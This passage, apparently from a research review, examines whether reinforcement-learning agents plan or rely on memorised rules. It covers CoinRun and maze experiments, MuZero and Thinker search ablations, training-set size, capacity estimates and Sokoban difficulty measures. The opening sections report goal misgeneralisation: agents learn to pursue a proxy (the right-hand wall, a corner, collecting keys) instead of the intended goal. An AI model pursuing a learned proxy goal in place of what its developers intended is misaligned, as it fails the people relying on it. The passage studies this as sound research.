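The researchers then made the wall passable to check whether the agents were heading for it or simply moving right. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate when the agent was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

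The same thing happened in mazes where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. After training with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

Another maze contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good rule. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they were already carrying.

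Later work confirmed the CoinRun result and showed why a raw score can be misleading without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it sought the coin. The paper suggests that its small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

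Training on so many levels did not help, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at seeking it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

An agent that runs past the coin may still be planning a route to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, where an agent acts capably towards the wrong goal, from a failure of capability, where it stops doing anything sensible. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a given path came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.9999 both for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be and for one that found the goal in its new place, but 0.07 for an agent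 that got stuck when its starting position changed. This calculation does not identify planning, because a simple rule for approaching a square would also produce goal-directed paths.

The Boxoban generator favours solutions that switch often between boxes, so its levels share regularities. An agent could learn which box usually needs to move first, and that rule would work just as often on the test levels as on the training levels.

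### Planning agents that generalise poorly

An agent that certainly plans may still do badly on new levels. MuZero, a DeepMind agent, learns a model of its environment and searches with it before each move. The search builds a tree of imagined moves. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + cπ(a)√N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average return found so far after action a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and π(a) is the probability that the network gives the action without searching. n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N is the total number of tries, and c is about 1.25. The formula favours actions that look good or that the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search updates the averages along the path that led there.

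After a set number of these simulations, MuZero chooses a move, favouring the moves tried most often during the search. Training also shifts the network's move probabilities towards the results of the search, so the network gradually learns to make good moves without searching.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much search contributes at each stage. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, 9×9 Go and the maze game Minipacman. The table gives median scores across the tasks, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

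| Version | Search used to compute what the network learns | Search used to choose moves in training | Search used to choose moves in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step only | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | One step only | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

More than four fifths of the improvement over the one-step version came from searching during training. Searching during the test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up and balances a jointed pendulum.

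Full MuZero solved 97% of Sokoban levels towards the end of training, and turning off search at test time did not do much harm. Without search, the agent is a feed-forward network. It owes its skill to planning during training, but it does not necessarily plan when it plays. Bush and colleagues would count it as a planner only if it forms and evaluates plans within its layers.

Agents often did not need deep search even in training. Those that searched only two steps ahead still learned to play Sokoban and Go reasonably well. Hamrick and colleagues therefore warn that popular test environments, including Sokoban, may not fully test sophisticated reasoning.

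They also let trained agents search more, with up to 625 simulations per move instead of the usual 10 to 50. Sokoban scores rose slightly and Minipacman scores fell. Across the tasks, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual search. Errors in the learned model could explain this, so the researchers replaced the model with the real game simulator. Even then, more search raised scores by a median of only about 2 points.

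Scores fell sharply when the agents used breadth-first search, which looks at every possible action before going deeper. In Sokoban, agents that examined all five actions and picked the one with the highest estimated value did much worse than when they followed the network's policy without searching. This is probably because training rarely includes the results of moves the network seldom makes, so its value estimates for them are poor. A planner can predict the result of a bad move perfectly and still choose it because it overestimates the value of the resulting position.

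Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some from the same generator and others with the standard hand-made layout. When the agents planned with the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations per move and then fell sharply. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes. The researchers concluded that planning alone is not enough for strong generalisation. Search cannot make up for a network whose preferences and value estimates do not carry over to new mazes, and an agent whose network does carry over may not need a model at all.

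This conclusion applies to limited search that relies on learned estimates. An exhaustive search with the correct rules and unlimited time would solve any solvable Sokoban level without learning anything. Minipacman is less suited to this kind of search because its ghosts move partly at random, so the agent cannot rely on a single sequence of moves worked out in advance.

Anand, Walker and colleagues had more success with MuZero on Procgen in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021). They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new levels, with scores scaled so that 1 was the maximum. An agent that used Q-learning, a method without a model or search, scored 0.36. When it also learned a model but did not plan with it, it scored 0.45. MuZero, which plans with its model, scored 0.50. So learning the model accounted for almost two thirds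 of MuZero's advantage over the Q-learning agent, probably because it taught the network to represent the game better.

Extra training in representing the game helped more than planning had. MuZero scored 0.64 when it also learned to predict its own future internal states. This kind of training helped little with only 10 training levels, but a lot with 100 or more.

MuZero did much worse when the task itself changed. Anand and colleagues trained it on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, where it succeeded 97.6% of the time, and then tested it on tasks it had never seen. It succeeded in 26.5% of those attempts, compared with 6.8% for the Q-learning agent. MuZero searched before every action, so the 71-point drop doesn't show that it was memorising. The new tasks rewarded different things, and an agent can't plan to get a reward if it doesn't know what earns it.

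### One network with and without search

It is cleaner to compare one trained network with and without search than to compare two different agents, which usually differ in much more than whether they plan. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) made this comparison in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, using a system that receives the rules of each puzzle in a formal language and so does not need to learn a model. Its network learns a value Q(s, a) for each action, based on how many moves remain to the goal.

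In greedy mode, the system makes the move with the highest value and repeats this until it succeeds or runs out of time. In search mode, it uses the known rules to explore possible moves before making any. It keeps a list of options and always explores the one with the highest

f(s, a) = g(s) + 2Q(s, a),

where g(s) is minus the number of moves taken to reach s. If a path leads to a dead end, the search continues from another option on the list. In greedy mode, the system has already made the fatal move.

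On new puzzles, the two modes gave these results:

| Puzzle | Greedy | With search |
|---|---|---|
| PushWorld, all variations | 93 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Sokoban, 10 by 10 with four boxes | 681 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% |

Search accounts for the extra 107 PushWorld puzzles, since the network was the same. But even the greedy mode did far better than the ordinary reinforcement-learning agents of Kansky and colleagues. Of these, DQN solved 20 of the 200 puzzles and PPO solved 11. The greedy system's advantage could come from receiving the rules and learning from the results of searches during training, so these scores alone don't show that it was looking ahead.

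Search helped much more here than it did for MuZero in Sokoban. The system explored about 1,800 options per puzzle in PushWorld and 207 in Sokoban. It also had the exact rules and could keep searching until it found a complete solution, so errors in its value estimates often slowed the search without making it fail.

Blocksworld and Spanner show the opposite effect. In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. An agent can always do this by following a simple rule. It puts every block on the table, then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts and needs a fresh spanner for each nut. Picking up every spanner on the way is enough.

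The test puzzles were far larger than those in training, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29, and the search stopped after exploring 10,000 options or running for an hour. Aichmüller and colleagues found that the network was still good at ranking the actions available in one position, which is all the greedy mode needs. It was worse at comparing actions from different positions, which the search must do to choose where to look next. The greedy mode scored higher without searching, so a higher score is not in itself evidence of planning.

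In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) made a similar comparison with an agent that learns how to plan. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps in a learned model. It chooses which moves to imagine and when to return to the current position and try others. After 50 million frames of training, it solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model.

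An agent's score depends on how it uses its model as well as on whether it has one. On training levels, a standard tree search using Thinker's model needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent. A low score may therefore come from inefficient planning.

Thinker also contains a base policy, a part of the network that learns to predict the agent's final choices without taking any imagined steps. It is close to the hypothetical network that Guez and colleagues described, which copies a planner's decisions. In Sokoban, the full agent solved significantly more held-out levels than the base policy, even at the end of training. On 57 Atari games, where 100% is human performance, the median score was 261% for the full agent, 160% for the base policy and 102% for an agent trained without the model. The base policy had apparently learned a good deal from the planner's decisions, but it could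 not replace the planning.

Removing planning can also lower a score for unrelated reasons. When Chung and colleagues trained a version of Thinker that took no imagined steps, it did worse than an ordinary agent without the model. They suspected that it relied too heavily on the value estimates it still received from the model and neglected the board. Hiding this information at random 20% of the time raised its performance to the ordinary agent's level.

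DRC has no separate model or search to turn off. The layers that might form a plan also process the board, so reducing the number of passes per move could harm both planning and board processing.

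## Varying the number of training levels and comparing learning speed

Researchers have also looked for signs of planning in how much training DRC needs. This is usually called sample efficiency, which can mean either the number of distinct levels an agent must train on before it does well on new ones or the number of moves it must make in training, regardless of level.

An agent that needs fewer levels to generalise may need more moves to learn. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes CoinRun agents that trained on 500 levels while the program sometimes replaced their chosen move with a random one. The random moves improved the agents' performance on new levels but slowed learning, so the researchers doubled the training to 512 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues therefore train Procgen agents on unlimited levels to measure how fast they learn, and on a fixed set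 to measure how well they generalise.

The number of training levels an agent needs and the speed at which it learns could both plausibly indicate planning, because the rules of Sokoban are the same in every level. An agent can see every kind of push in a fairly small number of levels, and a planner could then apply the rules to any new layout. However, a good rule of thumb might also take few levels to learn, and a planner may need a lot of practice to learn which plans are worth considering.

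### Training on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 Sokoban levels

Guez and colleagues trained two networks, DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1), on sets of 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 unfiltered levels. DRC(1,1) has a single layer and applies it once per move. All the agents then played the same held-out levels. An agent trained on fewer levels plays each one more often. A billion steps make at least 8.3 million episodes, which is an average of 8,300 attempts at each of 1,000 levels but perhaps only nine at each of 900,000.

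With 10,000 training levels, the gap between training and held-out scores was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) also had the smaller gap and the higher held-out score when trained on the other two sets of levels. The pattern was much the same in Boxworld, with training sets of about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels.

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data by playing, so a better agent may learn from positions that a worse one never reaches. To remove this difference in data, Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to copy an expert's moves on the training levels. The networks made similar numbers of errors on small training sets, but DRC(3,3) predicted the expert's moves better on held-out levels, so its advantage comes at least partly from the network itself.

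DRC(3,3) has only about 300,000 more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) than DRC(1,1), an increase of 17% by the paper's count, so it has little extra room to memorise levels and overfit. But it does about three times as much computation. This could let it work out an answer for a new layout where DRC(1,1) has to rely on what it has stored. It could also let the network take in more of the board before each move, which would help an agent that follows rules of thumb just as much.

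Agents with only 1,000 training levels did worse even on those levels than agents with larger sets did on theirs. This was also surprising, because a smaller set is usually easier to memorise when a network learns from worked answers. A reinforcement-learning agent receives no answers, so it can memorise only the solutions it finds. Guez and colleagues think a large set helps because it provides a natural progression from easier levels to harder ones. With few levels, an agent may settle into a habit that earns some reward, such as placing the easy boxes, and never discover how to finish. A poor score on a small training set is therefore not evidence that a network cannot memorise.

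### Whether the networks had room for the answers

One way to test the memorisation explanation is to estimate whether the network could store the solutions. None of these papers makes that comparison, so the figures below are a rough calculation, not a published result. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the median solution in the unfiltered training set is 30 moves long. Each move is in one of four directions and takes at most 2 bits to record, so a solution of median length takes at most 60 bits.

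| Training levels | Space for all solutions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 600,000 bits |
| 900,000 | 54 million bits |

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store by training language models on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing something about it. Each string had 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write out the strings with the trained model's help, and subtracted this from the number needed without it. As they added more strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 2.12 million parameters held about 7.8 million bits.

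Guez and colleagues report 2.04 million parameters for DRC(3,3), enough to store about 7.4 million bits at that rate. Taufeeque and colleagues count 1.29 million in their version, enough for about 4.6 million bits. They say the original team confirmed that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the published counts were typographical errors. With either count, the network has ample room for 10,000 solutions but at most about a seventh of the room needed for 900,000.

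Estimates of capacity vary. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) found about 5 bits per parameter in recurrent networks, which are closer to DRC. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in models that had to learn random labels. Across this range, and with either parameter count, DRC(3,3) could hold between 1 million and 10 million bits, which is still more than enough for 10,000 solutions but far too little for 900,000.

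The calculation takes capacities from networks that learned from correct answers, and DRC probably stores less because a reward contains less information about which move was right. It also leaves out whatever the network needs to recognise each level. The total depends on the average length, but the calculation uses the median. Using the average would raise the totals by only about an eighth, since the rewards that Taufeeque and colleagues report suggest that their trained agent needs about 34 moves on average to solve a level. On the other hand, many moves take less than 2 bits to record, because an agent in a corridor often has only one sensible way to go.

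The estimate rules out complete recall of the largest set, but the agent could still combine rules with recall. If a rule of thumb solved 95% of the 900,000 levels, the remaining 45,000 would take about 2.7 million bits to store, which would fit in the network at 3.6 bits per parameter.

Storage capacity also cannot explain the difference between the two networks at 10,000 levels. Both could probably store the solutions, and the larger network overfitted less. Morris and colleagues found that language models started to generalise when the training data exceeded their capacity. If DRC had generalised for the same reason, the smaller network should have reached its limit and started to generalise first.

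### How many levels other games require

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* tests many more training-set sizes, with 256 million training steps for each. The CoinRun agents use either a network with three convolutional layers or a deeper one. In another game, RandomMazes, the mazes have sides of 3 to 25 squares, and the agent has a memory but sees only the 9 by 9 area around it. The table gives the percentage of training levels solved, then the percentage of held-out levels solved.

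| Training levels | CoinRun, simple network | CoinRun, deeper network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

With 4,000 CoinRun levels, the simple network had a gap of nearly 12 points and the deeper one a gap of less than 2. DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3) differ in a similar way, but an agent can succeed in CoinRun by running right and avoiding obstacles. A more powerful network can therefore need fewer levels even in a game that requires little planning, so DRC(3,3)'s small gap is weaker evidence of planning.

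The maze agents still had a gap of more than 5 points with 32,000 training mazes, and the gap closed only at 128,000. Yet these mazes have no loops, so an agent could eventually reach the goal with the simple rule of following one wall, though not always within the 500-step limit. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on how easily training finds a general solution, as well as on how complicated that solution is.

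Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. In most games, agents trained on few levels overfitted strongly, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels could take as many as 10,000 training levels. Larger networks learned faster and generalised better.

Past a certain point, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels in many of the games. A variant of CoinRun with coins scattered across platforms shows this pattern. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels but only 2.2 on new ones, so they had mostly memorised. With 1,600 levels, the training average fell to 10.4. With unlimited levels, it rose to 16.0 and the agents did equally well on new levels. The average probably dipped in between because there were too many levels to memorise easily but too few to teach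 skills that worked on all levels.

### Rewards that no rule can predict

The size of the training set affects memorising and learning general skills at the same time. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, tried to isolate memorisation by making part of the reward arbitrary. They divided the possible situations in a task into three regions and, with a chosen probability, multiplied each region's reward by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each starting state but differed between starting states, so an agent could learn them only by memorising them.

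The experiments used simple control tasks, including Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball at a goal. Agents that always began from the same state learned the arbitrary rewards, while agents with 100 starting states largely ignored them and learned the real task. In Cartpole, their performance collapsed only when every region's reward was arbitrary.

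Zhang and colleagues say the network lacked the capacity to memorise the rewards for 100 starting states. That would mean storing only 300 multipliers, so it seems more likely that the multipliers were hard to learn than that the network had no room for them. In another of their tasks, an agent uncovered a picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and then named the digit. With randomly assigned labels, agents memorised the answers for all 10,000 training pictures, though this took a larger network.

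These experiments show under what conditions an agent can memorise, but not whether it does so when the rewards aren't arbitrary. Cartpole is also a weak test, because an agent that keeps the pole up to collect arbitrary rewards also does well at the original task. A similar test in Sokoban could give a bonus for one randomly chosen box in each level. An agent that reliably pushed that box first in training levels would have memorised something about those levels, although it might still plan the pushes.

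### How quickly the agents learn

Differences between networks are much larger early in training than at the end. After 20 million steps, the agents of Guez and colleagues solved these shares of the held-out Sokoban levels:

| Network | Held-out levels solved |
|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% |
| CNN | 25% |
| I2A | 21% |
| ResNet | 14% |
| VIN | 12% |
| Flat LSTM | 5% |
| ATreeC | 1% |

At 30 to 120 steps per episode, the agents had played about 170,000 to 670,000 episodes by then, fewer than the number of training levels, so they had met few levels often enough to memorise them. DRC had clearly learned something general very quickly, as one would expect of a planner. But I2A, VIN and ATreeC, which have planning built in, learned much more slowly. The ResNet was also far behind then, although it eventually solved 96% of the held-out levels.

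Learning speed depends partly on how well each network's design suits the puzzle. In the 32 by 32 grid mazes, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC and 3% for the CNN. VIN's planning method suits these mazes, and it has far fewer parameters. After ten million steps, DRC had overtaken VIN, solving 99% of levels compared with 97%.

Small design choices can also change how fast a network learns without changing its final performance. When Guez and colleagues removed the summary of the whole board that DRC gives every layer, the network learned much more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. I2A was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had to learn its predictive model while learning to play.

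Exploration also affects learning speed. An agent receives the 10-point bonus only when it finishes a level, so one that happens to finish a few levels early in training gets a useful signal sooner. As it improves, it reaches more positions from which it can succeed. A small initial advantage can therefore grow into a large one, whether or not the agent plans.

Researchers also tune some networks more carefully than others. Guez and colleagues tuned DRC's training settings on Sokoban, but they also tried 102 combinations for VIN and reported the average of the five best runs, so lack of tuning is unlikely to explain VIN's slow start. Later attempts to reproduce the DRC results show how much such details matter. Taufeeque and colleagues note that when Chung and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) to compare it with Thinker, it learned considerably more slowly and reached a lower peak than in the original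 work.

Taufeeque and colleagues put more effort into reproducing the original results, and chose one group of settings by testing both DRC(3,3) and the ResNet. After 100 million steps, DRC solved 95.4% of the unfiltered test levels and the ResNet solved 87.8%. DRC's faster learning therefore seems to come from the network itself, but the comparison does not show whether the cause is planning or a design that makes the board easier to process.

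### Puzzle solvers trained on 1,000 puzzles

More recent claims about learning from little data concern small networks that solve whole puzzles at once. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters and two parts that update at different rates, refining an answer over repeated passes. HRM learns from solved puzzles, so it does not have to discover solutions by exploring. According to the paper's summary, it performs nearly perfectly on difficult Sudokus and large mazes with only 1,000 training samples.

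The nearly perfect Sudoku results came from training on 3.83 million puzzles. With 1,000, HRM solved 55.0% of the test Sudokus and 74.5% of the mazes. These results are still striking, since an ordinary network of the same size solved no Sudokus or mazes under the same conditions.

The figure of 1,000 Sudokus also leaves out the altered copies, which have relabelled digits or rearranged rows and columns. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same recipe and reports 1,001,000 training puzzles after adding 1,000 copies of each original. The copies require no new solutions, but they teach the network which changes to a puzzle do not matter, something it would otherwise have to learn from more original puzzles.

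Copies also make memorising less practical. A Sudoku solution takes up to about 200 bits, so 1,000 solutions would easily fit in the network. A million would take up to 200 million bits if the network stored each separately, about twice what HRM could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. But training on copies does not fully teach HRM that the digits are interchangeable. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reports that HRM solves more Sudokus when it is also run on relabelled versions of them, which would make no difference if it treated all digits alike.

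Papers on later networks do not always count training data in the same way. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) uses 200 copies each of 5,000 original Sudokus, which gives the usual million examples but five times as many distinct puzzles. More worryingly, *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (2025) describes splitting a million copies of 1,000 puzzles into a training set of 800,000 and a test set of 200,000. If the split were random, almost every test puzzle would have hundreds of equivalent copies in the training set.

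Other researchers have removed parts of these networks to see which matter. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites an analysis of HRM by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle competition. Correcting the network's answer after each of several passes, each building on the last, raised its score on those puzzles from 19% to 39%. The two-speed design that gives HRM its name raised the score only from 35.7% to 39%.

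Jolicoeur-Martineau then built a simpler solver, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which repeatedly applies one two-layer network. It solved 87.4% of the test Sudokus with 5 million parameters instead of 27 million. A four-layer version, with fewer repetitions to keep the total computation about the same, solved only 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to overfitting on too little data.

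This comparison and the one by Guez and colleagues changed different things, so their results need not conflict even though they look opposite. Doubling TRM's layers doubled its parameters but left its computation about the same, whereas DRC(3,3) has only modestly more parameters than DRC(1,1) but does about three times the computation. TRM also benefits from more computation, since it solved only 73.7% with the same two layers but fewer repetitions. Both sets of results fit the idea that repeated computation helps a network generalise from few puzzles, while extra parameters can make it easier to overfit. More repetition does not always help, though, since TRM's score fell slightly when it repeated the computation more than in its best version.

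A high score from few puzzles can also depend on when training stops. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) trained several of these solvers on the same Sudoku data. TRM's held-out accuracy fell late in training and ended 11 points below its best.

The results also depend heavily on whether the network suits the puzzle. The version of TRM that solved 87.4% of the Sudokus uses a component with separate weights for each pair of squares, and it solved none of the mazes. When Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced this component with attention, which uses the contents of the squares to set how much they influence each other, the Sudoku score fell to 74.7% and the maze score rose to 85.3%. Both versions refine their answers repeatedly, so a network's score after training on 1,000 puzzles doesn't reliably measure how much it reasons.

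## Testing on harder and larger levels

New levels from the generator that made the training set are mostly of ordinary difficulty, and good rules of thumb may solve nearly all of them. Researchers have therefore also tested agents on levels harder or larger than those in training, where a planner might keep succeeding after rules of thumb begin to fail.

### What the shape of a difficulty curve could show

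In a difficulty sweep, researchers group new levels by some measure of difficulty, run the same frozen agent on each group and plot the share it solves. An agent that only recalls its training levels should solve almost none of the new ones, easy or hard, so its curve would stay near zero.

An agent that follows rules of thumb should have a downward slope. Suppose a level has k moments at which a wrong push would ruin it, and the agent's rule gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

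share solved = pᵏ.

With p = 0.98, the agent solves 90% of levels with five such moments, 67% of those with 20 and 36% of those with 50. A planner that has the rules of the game should solve nearly all levels until they require more lookahead than it can manage, and then its score should drop steeply.

Real curves are harder to tell apart. A planner with unreliable value estimates also has some chance of error at each decision, so its curve can slope like a rule-follower's. And a rule can fail suddenly if all levels above a certain difficulty contain a situation it doesn't cover.

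Small groups of levels also make it difficult to see how scores change as levels get harder or larger. *Lost in the Grid* (2026), which tests language models that can read images, uses 225 Sokoban levels, 25 for each combination of three board sizes and one, two or three boxes. With 25 levels, a score of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Pooling the three board sizes gives 75 levels for each number of boxes and reduces the error to about 6 points.

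### Measures of difficulty that disagree

The most common measures of a level's difficulty are the length of the shortest solution, the number of boxes, the size of the board and the number of positions a search program examines before solving it. Researchers can also call a level hard because a reference agent failed it.

These measures can rank the same two levels in opposite orders. In a corridor one square wide, with a single box in front of the agent and the target 20 squares beyond the box, the solution is 20 pushes in a straight line. The two-box level with the doorway, described at the start, takes 16 moves. A search program that considers only pushes, and rejects any push that leaves a box where it can never reach a target, would find 21 positions in the corridor and six in the two-box level. So the corridor is harder by solution length and search effort, but the two-box level is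 harder by number of boxes. An agent following the rule "push the nearest box to the nearest free target" would solve the corridor but fail the two-box level.

Data on human players show how weak some of these measures are. Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, analysed 785 hours of people solving Sokoban. Bento, Pereira and Lelis (2019), in *Procedural Generation of Initial States of Sokoban*, list the resulting rank correlations with solving time:

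- 0.47 for solution length
- 0.69 for the number of counterintuitive pushes, such as pushing a box away from its target first
- 0.82 for a measure of how far the puzzle splits into parts that the player can solve separately

*Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (Baghal, 2026) reports that the number of possible positions in a level was a very poor predictor of difficulty, with a correlation of −0.11. Baghal therefore rates levels by how many positions a search program examines, which is closer to the work of solving them. But Jarušek and Pelánek also found that the levels people find hard differ from those that are hard for computers, so a good measure for one kind of solver may not suit another.

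The number of positions a search program examines may also be a poor measure of how hard a level is for a neural network. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave DRC extra time to think, the levels that needed more of it tended to have longer optimal solutions, but they found no such relation with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search method. Their A* program estimated the remaining work by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls and other boxes. Levels that are hard for A* because this estimate is misleading may not be hard for DRC.

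The number of boxes is popular because it is easy to control. *PACE* (2026) uses it on the grounds that more boxes mean longer solutions on average. That depends on how the levels are made, as *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) shows. Its agent trained only on levels with four boxes and then played 10 by 10 levels from another generator, with these results:

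| Boxes | Levels solved | Average length of the generator's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 12.3 |
| 3 | 73.3% | 22.7 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 20.4 |
| 7 | 82.1% | 18.0 |
| 9 | 79.4% | 17.2 |

From three boxes upwards, the solutions get shorter, probably because a crowded board leaves less room to place boxes far from their targets. The agent's score rises slightly over the same range. Judged by solution length, the levels with nine boxes are easier than those with four, so the first two columns alone are not good evidence that the agent extrapolates well to nine boxes.

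The harder Sokoban levels in *CAST* (2026) have three boxes on a 7 by 7 board instead of two on a 6 by 6 board, so a lower score could come from either change. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tests the changes separately, with one box on a larger board and two boxes on a small board, and then together, with two boxes on a larger board. *Frontier Learning* (2026) points out that a small board with more boxes can be harder than a large one with fewer.

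### Boxoban levels that earlier agents failed

Guez and colleagues built Boxoban's medium and hard sets from levels that trained agents failed to solve. For the medium set, they trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they reset before every move, so it had to choose each move from the current board alone. It solved about 95% of ordinary levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed in all ten attempts.

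To build the hard set, Guez and colleagues first trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then ran it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed ten times.

Ten attempts remove most, but not all, of the levels that an agent fails through bad luck. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a level on each attempt will fail all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The harder sets therefore contain some levels that the reference agent could occasionally solve.

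"Hard" here means hard for one family of networks at one point in training. The hard set consists of levels that DRC(3,3) had failed to solve ten times. Guez and colleagues later tested DRC(9,1), a larger network of the same family that had been trained further, and it solved 80% of them.

The best scores within two billion training steps were 99% on unfiltered levels, 95% on medium levels and 80% on hard levels. Guez and colleagues trained some agents directly on medium levels, so these scores do not show how a single agent's performance changes with difficulty. After a billion steps on medium levels, DRC(9,1) solved 94% of the medium test levels and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) only on unfiltered levels, and after the same number of steps it solved 70.4% of medium levels. Some of the drop on medium levels therefore probably comes from unfamiliarity,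 which training on such levels can remove.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, on both sets. The table includes two pairs of networks that had equal scores on the unfiltered levels:

| Network and training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| DRC(3,3), 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
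| ResNet, 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% |
| DRC(3,3), 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| DRC(3,3), 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

After two billion steps, DRC leads the ResNet by 1.4 points on unfiltered levels and by 17 on medium ones. The medium set mostly magnifies an existing difference in general skill, so the wider gap offers little evidence that DRC solves levels in a different way, even though it is what one would expect if DRC planned and the ResNet did not. In the two pairs where the networks do equally well on unfiltered levels, the ResNet is 2 points ahead on medium levels in one and 7 points behind in the other.

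Doing well on medium levels also doesn't prove that an agent carries a plan from one move to the next. Guez and colleagues selected these levels because a network without memory failed them, but the ResNet, which also has no memory, solves 59% of them.

### A search program on the hard set

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(9,1) with Levin tree search, a method that uses a network's move probabilities to guide an explicit search. For each position n that it could explore next, the program calculates

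cost(n) = d(n) / π(n),

where d(n) is the number of moves from the start and π(n) is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to those moves. It always explores the position with the lowest cost. The number of positions it explores before finding a given solution is at most that solution's cost. If the network gives every move of a 30-move solution a probability of 0.9, the limit is about 700 positions. If it gives them 0.8, the limit is about 24,000.

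With a DRC(1,1) supplying the probabilities, the search solved 94% of the hard levels in 10 hours. DRC(9,1) solved 80% in under 48 minutes without a search program. These results are only loosely comparable, because the search used a weaker network and ran more than twelve times as long. Still, explicit search guided by a much smaller network could solve many of the levels that DRC(9,1) failed, so the computation DRC(9,1) does before each move does not fully replace that search.

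### From four boxes to seven

Guez and colleagues also took agents trained on levels with four boxes and tested them on boards of the same size with more boxes. With seven boxes, the share of levels solved fell by 3.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 18.5 points for DRC(1,1). Weber and colleagues had reported a drop of 34 points for I2A, their agent with built-in look-ahead.

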